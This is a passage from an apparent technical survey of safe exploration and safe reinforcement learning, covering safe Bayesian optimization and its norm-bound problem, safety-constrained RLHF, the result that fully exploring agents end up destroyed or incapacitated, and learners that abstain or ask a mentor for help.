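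The method also needs enough time to intervene. If an electrode setting causes pain immediately, as it might in the spinal therapy that SafeOpt was designed for, switching to a backup comes too late. Even on the pendulum, the theory assumes continuous monitoring, but the sensors reported only 50 times a second. The robot therefore has to switch a little before it reaches the border. The designer has to judge how early, based on how fast the machine moves.

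### A bound that engineers can't work out

Like the rover, GoSafe uses a confidence interval to assess safety. To choose a multiple of the standard deviation that provably works, it needs an upper limit, $B$, on the unknown safety function's complexity. Complexity here means the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which is roughly the set of functions that can be built from a given kernel.

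The kernel can be pictured as a bump of height 1 that fades with distance. Adding up bumps centred at different settings $x_s$, each scaled by some factor $\alpha_s$, gives a function $f$ with norm $\|f\|_k$:

$$f(x)=\sum_s \alpha_s\,k(x,x_s), \qquad \|f\|_k^2=\sum_s\sum_t \alpha_s\,\alpha_t\,k(x_s,x_t)$$

The same change in value over a shorter distance gives a function a larger norm. For example, a function made of two bumps can have the value 1 at one setting and −1 at another. If the settings are far apart, the bumps barely overlap, so scaling them by 1 and −1 is enough and the norm is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4. If the settings are so close that $k=0.9$ between them, the bumps nearly cancel out, so they have to be scaled by 10 and −10, and the norm rises to $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5.

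The limit $B$ affects the width of the interval directly:

$$|f(x)-\mu_t(x)| \;\le\; \left(B+\text{a term for noise}\right)\sigma_t(x)$$

If the standard deviation at an untried setting is 0.2 and noise is negligible, $B=5$ allows for an error of 1, while $B=1$ allows for only 0.2. An engineer who sets $B=1$ when the true norm is 5 may therefore let the algorithm certify settings that fail.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that there is currently no way to derive a reliable limit on the norm from the kind of things an engineer may know, such as the weight of the pole and the power of the motor. They conclude that algorithms like SafeOpt can't ensure safety in practice as long as they depend on such a limit.

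Most users never face this problem because their programs skip the calculation. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, the longer study behind that paper, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used a rule of thumb instead, so the guarantee no longer applied. These implementations include GoSafe, which set its caution parameter to a constant 3. The proof therefore doesn't cover GoSafe's results on the pendulum, which are evidence only about that pendulum and those settings.

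Fiedler and colleagues tested both problems in simulations. With a constant multiple, the confidence intervals sometimes missed the true function by a wide margin, even in fairly easy cases. With a valid formula for the multiple, SafeOpt stayed safe when it had a correct limit on the norm, but an incorrect limit led to significant safety violations.

Their alternative, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), judges safety without the norm, using a slope limit $L$ and a limit $E$ on the measurement error. Much as in the nine-state example, a setting at distance $d$ from one with a measured value of $y$ counts as safe if $y-E-L\,d$ is at least the safety threshold. The Gaussian process only chooses which safe setting to try next, so a poor choice of kernel can waste trials but can't make them unsafe. In simulations, LoSBO also found good settings more effectively than the corrected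 SafeOpt on several kinds of function.

One advantage of a slope limit is that engineers can sometimes get it from physics or a detailed simulator. But it is still an assumption about untested settings, and Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that estimating it is about as hard as estimating the norm. They describe a system in which every step multiplies the distance from a target by the controller's setting. With a setting of 0.9999, the distance shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size over 100,000 steps. With 1.0001, it grows about 22,000-fold. The sharpest changes may therefore lie where the unsafe settings begin, and a safe learner has no data there.

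### Does estimating the bound remove the assumption?

Another approach, *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024), estimates the norm during learning. It starts from the function that best fits the measurements so far. That function's norm tends to be too low, so a neural network trained on artificial functions with known norms predicts the true norm. The algorithm then generates thousands of random functions that also fit the measurements and checks that the prediction exceeds their average norm by a statistical margin. For a test function with a norm of 1, the bound this check required fell from 5.71 after 5 measurements to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

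The later study by Tokmak and colleagues replaces the average with a stricter check. With their settings, the bound must exceed the norms of about 92 per cent of 1,000 random functions. They also prove that the resulting algorithm is safe with high probability, a proof the PACSBO paper had left for future work.

Both studies compared their algorithms with versions of SafeOpt that had to rely on a fixed guess:

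| True norm | Guess given to SafeOpt | What SafeOpt did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | Stayed safe but explored slowly |
| 2 | 0.4 | Tried unsafe settings |
| 5 | 25 | Stayed safe but didn't find the best setting in the time allowed |
| 5 | 1 | Tried unsafe settings |

The estimating algorithms stayed safe in all these comparisons. Both also tuned a real Furuta pendulum without a failure, PACSBO in 15 trials and its successor in 30. In a larger test on 200 artificial functions, the successor's estimate was too low for two, or 1 per cent, compared with the 10 per cent its guarantee allows.

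These are good results, but estimating the norm from data replaces one assumption with another. For any finite set of measurements, some function fits them all but drops sharply at an untried setting, and its norm can be arbitrarily large. An estimator gives the same result for this function as for a gentle one with the same measurements, so if the drop is sharp enough, the estimated norm is too low.

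An assumption about which functions are likely rules out the sharp drop. PACSBO assumes that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the real one. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail if the real function is very complicated and there are few measurements. PACSBO's successor assumes that the real norm comes from the same distribution as the random ones. Tokmak and colleagues say that nobody has access to nature's distribution and that their method in effect imposes a prior. The test on 200 functions couldn't reveal a bad prior, because those functions were also random sums of bumps.

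Still, this is probably a better assumption than a fixed guess, because the estimate can rise if the measurements are more jagged than expected. Both algorithms also estimate separate norms for small areas around the measurements, so a sudden change far away doesn't have to make them more cautious nearby.

### Learning how the robot moves

GoSafe learns which settings work without learning the robot's dynamics, the rules that govern its motion. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that does learn the dynamics. Where the algorithm is uncertain about them, it plans optimistically to explore, but it assumes the worst about safety. The paper proves that the algorithm stays safe while learning and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time, provided that the dynamics and the safety constraints are regular enough. A practical version can learn from images.

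In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025), Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues point out that methods of this kind need to reset the robot between trials, which is often impossible outside a laboratory. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025), for example, allows only trials that will probably end where the system can be reset. Prajapat and colleagues instead let the robot learn in one continuous run.

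The robot keeps track of every model of its dynamics that fits the data so far. It looks for a plan that is safe under all these models and ends in a region the robot already knows is safe. Under at least one of the models, the plan must also pass through a state where the robot would learn a lot.

A drone may need to learn how air behaves close to a wall. One of its models predicts that a certain plan will take it there, another predicts that it will stay a metre further out, and all its models predict that it won't hit the wall. If the drone gets close, it can measure the effect of the air. If it doesn't, it learns something about its dynamics, because the first model was wrong, but it still has no measurements from beside the wall.

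Prajapat and colleagues call their goal "maximum safe dynamics learning". In finite time, the robot should certify every policy that is safe by a chosen margin and connected to its initial safe policies by a continuous series of safe ones. They prove that their method achieves this with high probability, and they tested it on car racing and drone navigation. The robot still can't reach safe policies that are separated from its initial ones by unsafe policies, since finding them could require running an unsafe one.

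The method also needs a known limit on the norm, so it has the same problem that Fiedler and colleagues described. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* suggests setting the limit deliberately high when the right one is unknown, although this slows exploration. But the designer would still need some idea of the true value to know that the limit was high enough.

### What the newest methods need at the start

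*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies safe exploration to a common way of training language models, in which people judge the models' answers. The aim is to make the model more helpful while keeping its harmlessness scores above set thresholds. The method looks for improvements by trying slightly altered versions of the model, which must also meet the thresholds.

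With high probability, the method never violates a threshold, but it has to start from a model that already meets every threshold by some margin. It estimates the remaining margins cautiously and limits each update so that none shrinks by more than half.

Chen and colleagues compared their method with one that only has to meet the thresholds on average over the whole training run. In an artificial task, about two thirds of the models the other method produced during training were below a threshold, while none of theirs were. They then adjusted eight parameters of a small language model, using simulated judges. Their method raised the model's helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 with no estimated violations. The other method reached 2.94, but 43.5 per cent of its intermediate models were below the threshold.

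A model that meets these thresholds can still give a harmful answer, because the thresholds apply to its expected score. The guarantee also requires many human judgements, and halving the permitted error multiplies that number by 256, according to the leading term in the paper's formula.

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study agents with several goals, such as speed and low energy use. They assume the agent knows a policy that is safe with room to spare, such as a very cautious driving program, so that they can rule out safety violations from the start. If the agent doesn't know how safe this policy is, it can find out by running the policy repeatedly.

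Before each episode, the agent chooses at random between the safe policy and an untested one, with probabilities that keep the expected cost within the limit. Suppose an episode has ten steps that cost at most 1 each, the limit on the expected total is 1, and the safe policy costs 0.2. In the first episode, the untested policy picks actions at random, so it could cost up to 10. The agent can run it with a probability of about one in twelve and keep the expected cost within the limit. This counts as zero violation, even though an episode with the untested policy could cost ten times the limit. This guarantee is much weaker than GoSafe's, which applies to every state the robot passes through.

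If the agent doesn't know any safe policy, Li and colleagues let it violate the limit during an initial estimation phase, while it looks for one. Every policy it uses after that must meet the limit. The total violation is "constant", meaning that it doesn't keep growing as the agent continues, but it needn't be small. With ten steps, ten states, two actions and a safety margin of 1, the formula allows for an estimation phase of about two million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The agent can survive this phase because each step can add only a bounded amount to the violation and every episode starts afresh.

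## An agent in a world where one mistake can be final

An agent that starts over after every trial can break things while it learns, because the damage doesn't last. An agent with only one life can't start over. If some mistakes are permanent and nobody has told it which states are safe, it could try everything or try only what it already trusts, but either policy can go badly.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent that explores enough to guarantee it will eventually perform well in any world will end up destroyed or incapacitated. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that can always decline to act, and show that declining can be about as bad as a disaster.

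### Optimal from here on

The agent that Cohen and colleagues consider acts in an endless series of rounds, without restarts. After each action, it receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The world can be any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate, so its rules may change over time or depend on something the agent did long ago. The value of a policy $\pi$ in a world $\nu$ is a weighted average of the rewards still to come:

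$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\right], \qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward in round $k$, the weight $\gamma_k$ sets how much that round matters, and $h_{<t}$ is everything that happened before round $t$. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the value of the best possible policy from the same point.

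An agent is asymptotically optimal if the shortfall $V^*_\nu - V^\pi_\nu$ disappears over time, with probability 1, in every such world. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) introduced two versions of this standard. The strong version requires the shortfall itself to approach zero, while the weak version requires this only of its running average, so the agent may keep making bad choices as long as they become rare enough. If one slot machine pays out two thirds of the time and another one third, a strongly optimal agent's probability of choosing the better machine has to approach 1, while a weakly optimal agent only needs the share of rounds it spends on that machine to approach 1.

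This standard seems modest because nothing the agent does early on counts against it. As with Hutter's way of counting mistakes, there is also no penalty for falling into a trap, since both values in the shortfall are measured from the agent's current situation. An agent that earns 0.6 per round when it could earn 0.7 isn't optimal, but one stuck in a pit where every action earns 0.1 is, because its shortfall is zero. Leike and Hutter had already noted that an agent can meet the weak standard by walking into a trap.

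### Why the agent can never stop testing

Suppose a robot has pressed a red button nine times without any effect. In one possible world, the button never does anything. In a second, otherwise identical world, the tenth press brings a reward of 1 in every later round. The robot can't tell which world it is in unless it presses the button again.

Suppose the robot's value stays below 0.9 and it never presses the button a tenth time. In the second world, the robot could have had a value of 1 at any moment by pressing, so its shortfall never drops below 0.1 and it isn't asymptotically optimal there. But the second world is only slightly more complicated than the first, and a computer could calculate its probabilities too, so the guarantee has to cover it, and the robot must press a tenth time. The same argument applies to every later press, so the robot presses the button infinitely often.

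The argument works only if the agent has something to gain, since an agent already in heaven could stop testing buttons without losing anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore make a "No Heaven" assumption that, in the true world, no course of action has a value that approaches 1. The agent may get a perfect reward now and then, even infinitely often, but its rewards can't stay near-perfect forever.

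The proof applies beyond buttons to any plan, of any length, that a computer could carry out, starting in any situation that keeps recurring and that a computer could recognise. A strongly optimal agent will carry out that plan from that situation infinitely often. The result for weakly optimal agents is slightly narrower, because the situation has to recur in more than a vanishing share of rounds.

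### Destroyed or incapacitated

Now suppose each press of the button has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the robot. Its chance of surviving $n$ presses is then at most $0.99^n$, which is 37 per cent after 100 presses and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. Because the robot would never stop pressing, its chance of surviving forever is zero.

The theorem generalises this to any event. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible only as long as the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it. This means there is a computable plan, a number of steps $k$, a recognisable situation that recurs forever, and a fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$ such that following the plan for $k$ steps from that situation causes the event with probability greater than $\varepsilon$.

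The theorem applies to every event, so Cohen and colleagues don't need to define destruction. It could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything. Under any definition, an agent that remains able to destroy itself will eventually do so.

The word "incapacitated" is more debatable. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before it could no longer destroy itself, since even a pen gives a patient in a mental hospital the means of self-harm. They admit that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the ability to destroy itself. It also wouldn't suit a robot whose owners had fenced off every cliff, or an agent that still faces danger but whose risk per attempt keeps shrinking towards zero. In that last case no fixed $\varepsilon$ exists, so destruction counts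 as inaccessible. The theorem's conclusion is therefore less bleak than its title suggests when somebody has made the world safe. The theorem also sets no time limit, so an agent could work well for centuries before being destroyed or incapacitated.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, had reached much the same conclusion less formally, arguing that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps because any of them might contain treasure. He also shows that the problem goes away in recoverable worlds, which he defines by comparing two agents. One behaves as badly as possible until round $t$ and perfectly afterwards, and the other behaves perfectly from the start. The world is recoverable if the difference between their expected values at round $t$ approaches zero as $t$ grows. In such a world, with suitable weights on future rewards, an agent whose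 expected shortfall approaches zero also has regret that grows more slowly than linearly.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no computable agent can be asymptotically optimal, so a program can only approximate such an agent. Cohen and colleagues tested approximations of three asymptotically optimal agents in a simulated 10 by 10 grid. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of containing a trap, and an agent that fell into one received a reward of −30 in every later round. All three explored until they fell into traps. An agent called Mentee, which left its exploration to a mentor, did better.

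### Would a Bayesian agent do better?

One might object that nobody should want an agent to do well in every computable world, since these include worlds where gravity suddenly reverses. One of the paper's three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although it bothered him that he might be missing out. A Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises its expected reward under its prior, can also choose not to test such a possibility. AIXI, the idealised agent of this kind, isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worth it. Cohen and colleagues call this behaviour reasonable.

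They illustrate this with a choice between two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 either always gives 0, or gives 1 from some unknown round onward and 0 before that. The agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to Action 1 always giving 0 and 0.25 to it giving 1 from the first round, and spreads the remaining 0.25 over later starting rounds. Rewards in each round count 0.9 times as much as those in the round before.

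Always choosing action 0 has a value of 0.5. If the agent tries action 1 in the first round and goes back to action 0 if it fails, a failed try has a value of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, because the agent loses one round's reward. A successful try has a value of 1. The expected value is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875,$$

so trying is better than not trying. Suppose the agent also tries action 1 in round 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting date up to then, and the probability of "never" rises to 102/103, or about 99 per cent. Even on the most generous assumption about the other 1 per cent, one more try is now worth at most $0.99 \times 0.45 + 0.01 \times 1$, or about 0.455. That is less than 0.5, so the agent gives up on action 1 for good.

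Cohen replies to the objection that a Bayesian agent's exploration depends entirely on its prior, so nothing guarantees that it will balance learning and safety correctly. The same example supports him. An agent that began 99 per cent sure of "never" would make the last calculation in the first round and never try action 1. If action 1 in fact gave a reward from the start, the agent would get 0.5 per round forever instead of 1.

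Leike and Hutter construct dogmatic priors that can make any computable policy nearly optimal, even doing nothing. So if we know only that an agent is Bayes-optimal, we can't tell whether it will explore recklessly or sit still.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling as a remedy for bad priors. The agent draws a possible world at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then draws again. Since the true world keeps some probability, the agent will keep drawing it and learn how to act there. But Thompson sampling is one of the three methods whose agents ended in traps on the grid.

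### An agent that can always decline

Liaw and Plaut give the agent a safe alternative. In each round it sees an input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers that describes the situation, and chooses whether to commit or abstain. If it commits, it runs a policy already trained for the task. The reward is at most 1, but it can be negative without limit. If it abstains, it gets 0 and learns nothing about the reward it would have received by committing.

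For example, the agent could be a delivery drone whose autopilot learned to fly in calm weather. The input describes today's weather, and abstaining means staying on the ground. Perfectly calm weather is $x=0$, and the distance $\|x\|$ from it measures how unfamiliar the conditions are. Liaw and Plaut assume that committing has a positive payoff at $x=0$ and that the payoff changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. They prove two impossibility results, one about agents that commit too readily and one about situations in which caution doesn't help.

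For the first, let $L=1$ and let the payoff for committing be $1-\|x\|$. The distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Every single distance is finite, but each possibility adds 1 to the average, so the average distance is infinite. An agent that commits at distance $d$ gets $1-d$ when it could have had 0, so its regret is $d-1$. If it always commits in the first round, whatever the weather, its expected regret in that round alone is

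$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac14\cdot 3+\tfrac18\cdot 7+\dots = \tfrac12+\tfrac34+\tfrac78+\dots = \infty$$

Later rounds can't reduce this, because regret in a round is never negative. The same proof works for any $L$ above zero and any distribution of inputs with an infinite average distance.

Standard bandit algorithms are vulnerable to this because they begin by trying every action at least once. The agent has to look at the input before it decides. Waiting for a fixed number of rounds or committing only with some fixed probability doesn't help. A real drone can't lose an infinite amount, but the example shows how rare extreme conditions can dominate the average loss from a careless trial.

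### When every input is unfamiliar

The second result concerns an agent that does look at the input but never sees a familiar one. Suppose $L=1$, the run lasts 100 rounds, and every input is at distance 100 from the origin. There are two equally likely worlds. The reward for committing is $1-\|x\|$ in the harmful world, which is −99 at this distance, and 1 everywhere in the harmless world. Both worlds satisfy the slope limit and give a reward of 1 at $x=0$, so nothing the agent knows in advance makes either more likely.

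Until the agent first commits, it sees only zeros in both worlds. Its decision to commit therefore can't depend on which world it is in, and when it first commits there is still an even chance that the world is harmful. If it ever commits, its expected regret is at least half of 99, or 49.5. If it never commits, it has no regret in the harmful world but misses a reward of 1 in each of 100 rounds in the harmless one, so its expected regret is 50. If it decides by tossing coins, its expected regret is a weighted average of the regrets in these cases, so it is also at least 49.5.

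If committing gives a clear result, a few strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | Regret in the harmful world | Regret in the harmless world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never commit | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Commit in round 1, continue only if it pays | 99 | 0 | 49.5 |
| Wait ten rounds, then do the same | 99 | 10 | 54.5 |

Every strategy also has regret of at least 49.5 in one of the two worlds, because two numbers can't both be below their average. For a run of $T$ rounds with all inputs at distance $T$, the two bounds become $(LT-1)/2$ and $T/2$. Both grow linearly with $T$, so no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than that.

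Measured by expected regret, committing immediately is slightly better than never flying. Most drone owners would probably disagree. Expected regret counts one crash that costs 99 the same as 99 missed deliveries that cost 1 each, and an owner who can't afford the crash should prefer not to fly.

The proof also depends on the inputs moving further away as the run gets longer. If they stayed at a distance of 100 while the run lasted a million rounds, the agent would lose at most 99 from a single trial, which is little compared with the million it might gain. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that a mistake in their model is irreparable only for a run of a given length. The traps that Cohen and colleagues study stay irreparable however long the run is.

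### Committing only near familiar inputs

If the inputs come from a fixed distribution, the agent can do better. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm first draws a trusted region around the familiar point, with a radius of $\ln T$, which is 4.6 for a run of 100 rounds and 13.8 for a run of a million. The agent always abstains outside this region.

Inside, it divides the region into small cubes of side $w$ and commits by default, keeping an average of the results in each cube. It stops committing in a cube for good once

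$$\hat\mu + \gamma(k) + L\sqrt{n}\,w < 0$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the average result there and $\gamma(k)$ is a margin for noise that shrinks as the number of trials $k$ grows. The last term allows for differences within the cube, whose longest diagonal is $\sqrt{n}\,w$. So the agent gives up on a cube only when even an optimistic estimate is negative.

This agent needs evidence of harm before it leaves a cube alone, unlike the simulated Mars rover, which needed evidence of safety before it entered a square. The agent will therefore make harmful commitments inside the trusted region, so it doesn't obey a safety constraint in this report's sense. It does avoid any loss too large for the run to absorb. With $L=1$ and a million rounds, the slope limit means that no commitment in the region can lose much more than 14.

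The region is wider for longer runs because they can absorb larger losses. The region doesn't grow during a run, however well the agent does near the edge. Liaw and Plaut suggest that good results in a cube could justify extending the region around it, but they leave this for later work.

Their guarantee is that expected regret grows no faster than

$$T^{\,1-\frac{1}{n+2}}\,(\ln T)^{n+1}\,(L+\sigma^2) \;+\; p_T\,T$$

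up to a constant factor. Here $\sigma$ measures the noise in the results, and $p_T$ is the probability that an input lies at least $\ln T$ away from the familiar point. The first term covers mistakes inside the trusted region. The second covers opportunities that the agent misses outside it. For any fixed distribution, the region eventually takes in nearly all inputs as $T$ grows, so the average regret per round approaches zero. In the earlier example every input lay outside the region, so $p_T$ was 1 and the second term was $T$, as the impossibility result requires.

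The guarantee weakens considerably as the number of input dimensions, $n$, grows. The power of $T$ in the first term is 2/3 for $n=1$ and 11/12 for $n=10$, and a power of 1 would mean no learning at all. The logarithms weaken the guarantee further. Even for $n=1$, if $L+\sigma^2$ and the constant factor are both 1, the first term is about 1.9 million for a run of a million rounds, while an agent that always abstained would lose at most a million. At a billion rounds the first term falls to about 43 per cent of $T$. The guarantee is therefore useful only for very long runs with simple inputs, and is almost useless for an agent that sees the world through a camera.

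It also requires the inputs to be independent draws from one distribution, which rules out a storm that builds over several days. The agent has to know $L$, the noise level and $T$ in advance, though there is a standard way to avoid needing $T$. Abstaining also always has to be safe, which is true for a drone that can stay on the ground but not for one already in the air.

Liaw and Plaut ran simulations with one-dimensional inputs and up to 500,000 rounds. The payoff for committing was either 1 everywhere or $1-|x|$. The inputs came from a normal distribution or from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often. They compared their algorithm with a standard one that explores without caution:

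| Payoff for committing | Inputs | Standard algorithm | Cautious algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere | Either kind | Did well | Did well |
| $1-\lvert x\rvert$ | Normal | Did well | Did well |
| $1-\lvert x\rvert$ | Cauchy | Very high regret | Learned where to commit |

Caution mattered only where unfamiliar inputs were both common and harmful. Liaw and Plaut describe these tests as small illustrations. They included no other risk-sensitive algorithm because they found none that would make a fair comparison.

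Within a run, the cautious agent never learns what committing would bring outside its trusted region. With 500,000 rounds, the region's radius is about 13, and roughly 5 per cent of the Cauchy inputs fall outside it. The agent abstains on these inputs whether committing would gain 1 or lose 1,000, so its records are the same in both cases. If committing would gain 1 everywhere, the agent misses about one reward in twenty.

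### When the agent survives its mistakes

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) assumes neither a safe seed nor smoothness, and its learner cannot abstain. The learner still finds every unsafe action after a finite expected number of rounds.

In the paper's simplest case, the learner faces a row of slot machines, some of which may cause damage each time the learner plays them. It plays machines at random and drops any machine as soon as that machine causes damage. Safe machines never cause damage, so the learner never drops one. An unsafe machine that causes damage with probability $\mu_a$ on each play lasts $1/\mu_a$ plays on average, so the expected number of plays on unsafe machines, which the paper calls exposure, is at most the sum of $1/\mu_a$ over those machines.

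Suppose there are ten machines, three of them unsafe, and each unsafe one causes damage on one play in ten. If the learner picks evenly among the machines still on its list, its chance of damage starts at 3 per cent per round. It finds the first unsafe machine after 33 rounds on average, the second after another 45 and the last after another 80, about 158 in all. By then it has played unsafe machines about 30 times and suffered damage exactly three times.

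The learner gets no signal that it has found the last unsafe machine. To work out how long to keep playing, it needs a lower limit on how often an unsafe machine causes damage. A machine that causes damage once in a million plays would take a million plays on average to detect.

If people will tolerate some damage, such as one failure in ten plays, the learner can't reject a machine at the first failure. Castellano and colleagues use a statistical test that keeps count of each machine's failures and rejects the machine when the evidence against it is strong enough. A stricter test wrongly rejects fewer safe machines but needs more plays to reject the unsafe ones.

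They also extend the method to robots and other agents whose actions change their situation, so that damage may appear several steps after the action that made it unavoidable. The expected number of trials is still finite, but the proof assumes the learner can try any action from any state, in any order. In practice, somebody would have to repair the robot after each crash and put it in the state needed for the next trial.

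In a simulation, a robot learned over two million episodes which moves lead to collisions in a square room with an obstacle. Each collision only ended the episode. A robot with this knowledge then learned to reach a target, and succeeded in all 100 test runs at each stage of training. An ordinary learner succeeded in only 49 of 100 after 20,000 episodes, and did no better after 50,000. The comparison doesn't count the collisions in the two million earlier episodes.

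The decisive assumption is that the learner survives damage with its abilities intact. Castellano and colleagues count each unsafe event as one unit, however many came before it, and say that such events are unavoidable during training. If the first damage destroyed the learner and nothing else about the ten machines changed, the learner would last 33 rounds on average. Two of the three unsafe machines would still be on its list, and it could not use what it had learned about the third.

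## A learner that can ask a mentor

A driver who has just moved to the town with the old wooden bridge can't safely test it, but she can ask a colleague how he would get to work. Suppose he would take the bridge in town A, where it is sound, and the ring road in town B, where the bridge is rotten. She can then learn which town she is in by asking one question. Asking is another permitted action, and it lets her distinguish the two worlds because his answer differs between them.

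If the colleague knows nothing about the bridge and would take the ring road in both towns, she will never learn from him whether the bridge is safe, however often she asks. If he recommends the bridge in both towns without ever having driven over it, she will follow his advice and end up in the river in town B.

Plaut and colleagues study how rarely a learner can ask a mentor for help and still do almost as well as the mentor in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026). A mentor is a person or system that shows the learner what to do when asked. The learner can't start over, and some of its mistakes are permanent. It can't rely on asking once in every state, because it may never see exactly the same state twice. It sees the mentor's action only when it asks, and it never sees rewards.

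As the run gets longer, both the learner's average regret and the share of steps in which it asks should approach zero. Regret compares the learner's reward with what the mentor's policy would earn, and that policy needn't be the best one. The mentor and the learner start in the same state but can then reach different ones. If the mentor goes to heaven and the learner to hell, the learner's regret is nearly the whole reward, even if it acts as well as possible in hell.

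### Asking about unfamiliar cases

Imagine a young forager who has to decide whether to eat or leave each mushroom she finds. Her aunt, a lifelong forager, is the mentor. The mushrooms differ only in how dark they are, on a scale from 0 to 10.

Plaut and colleagues assume that advice about one case is nearly as good for a similar one, which they call local generalization. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ causes no catastrophe, and $\pi^m(s)$ is the mentor's action there, then for any two states $s$ and $s'$

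$$|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))| \le L\,\|s-s'\|$$

Suppose $L=0.02$ and a forager has a mushroom like one her aunt once handled, except that her aunt's was half a point lighter. If the forager treats hers the same way, she adds at most one percentage point to her risk.

At each step, the learner does the following:

1. It predicts what the mentor would do. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy, such as "eat everything paler than 3.7", and picks an action with a probability equal to the total weight of the policies that recommend it.
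2. It looks through the unfamiliar cases it has asked about and finds the most similar one in which the mentor took the predicted action.
3. If that case differs by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$, or there is no such case, the learner asks, copies the mentor and adds the new case to its list. Otherwise it takes the predicted action.

The learner also asks the mentor at random now and then, whether or not the case is familiar, and reduces the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.

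Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and the aunt has eaten a mushroom of darkness 2 and left one of darkness 6:

| New mushroom | Predicted action | Closest case with that action | What the forager does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | Eat | 0.3 away | Eats it without asking |
| 2.3 | Leave | 3.7 away | Asks |
| 4 | Eat | 2 away | Asks |
| 5.8 | Leave | 0.2 away | Leaves it without asking |

The forager asks before leaving a mushroom of darkness 2.3, even though she knows a similar one, because the assumption covers only actions that the mentor took in similar cases. When the algorithm asks a random question in a familiar case, it still takes its predicted action, even if the mentor's answer differs. It uses the answer only to improve later predictions, whereas a sensible forager would follow her aunt's advice.

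### Why similarity isn't enough

The forager also needs to know roughly what kind of rule her aunt follows. In the earlier paper *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues prove that without this knowledge, a learner that asks for help less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is never at risk.

The proof divides the range of inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is always safe, and knowing which one doesn't help the learner predict the safe action in the next section. The other action is safe at the edges of the section and riskiest in the middle. Suppose there are 10,000 sections of equal width on a scale from 0 to 1, inputs arrive evenly, and $L=1$. A wrong action then has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. A learner that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds gets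 no advice about at least 9,000 sections. If it guesses wrong in half of them, it takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the learner knows a limited class of policies that includes the mentor's. They measure the size of the class by its VC dimension $d$, the size of the largest set of states on which policies in the class can produce every combination of two possible actions. For rules of the form "eat everything paler than some limit", $d$ is 1, because the limit can be set to eat or leave any one mushroom, but no limit lets the learner eat the darker of two mushrooms and leave the paler one.

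The states must also be somewhat random. If an adversary could choose each one freely, the class would have to meet a stricter condition, which even these simple rules don't meet.

Similarity is necessary too. If every departure from the mentor's policy were fatal, the learner would have to avoid every wrong prediction, which the earlier paper shows is impossible for a learner that rarely asks.

### From few mistakes to high reward

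The main proof has three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. The figures below are for a million steps in one dimension with $L = d = 1$, and they leave out constants and logarithms.

At first, the learner receives the mentor's answer after every prediction. Because the mentor's policy is in the learner's class, the learner makes only about $d\log T$ mistakes in $T$ steps. In the first reduction, it receives the answer in only $k$ randomly chosen steps on average, which multiplies the number of mistakes by up to $T/k$. With the paper's choice of $k$, about 31,600, the learner makes about 32 mistakes.

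The second reduction limits the harm from each mistake. The learner asks the mentor whenever a case is unfamiliar, so acting on a wrong prediction adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to its risk. The paper sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.001, so 32 mistakes add about 0.03 to the risk of catastrophe over the whole run. In longer runs, the learner sets a lower threshold and asks more often in total, and the total added risk shrinks towards zero.

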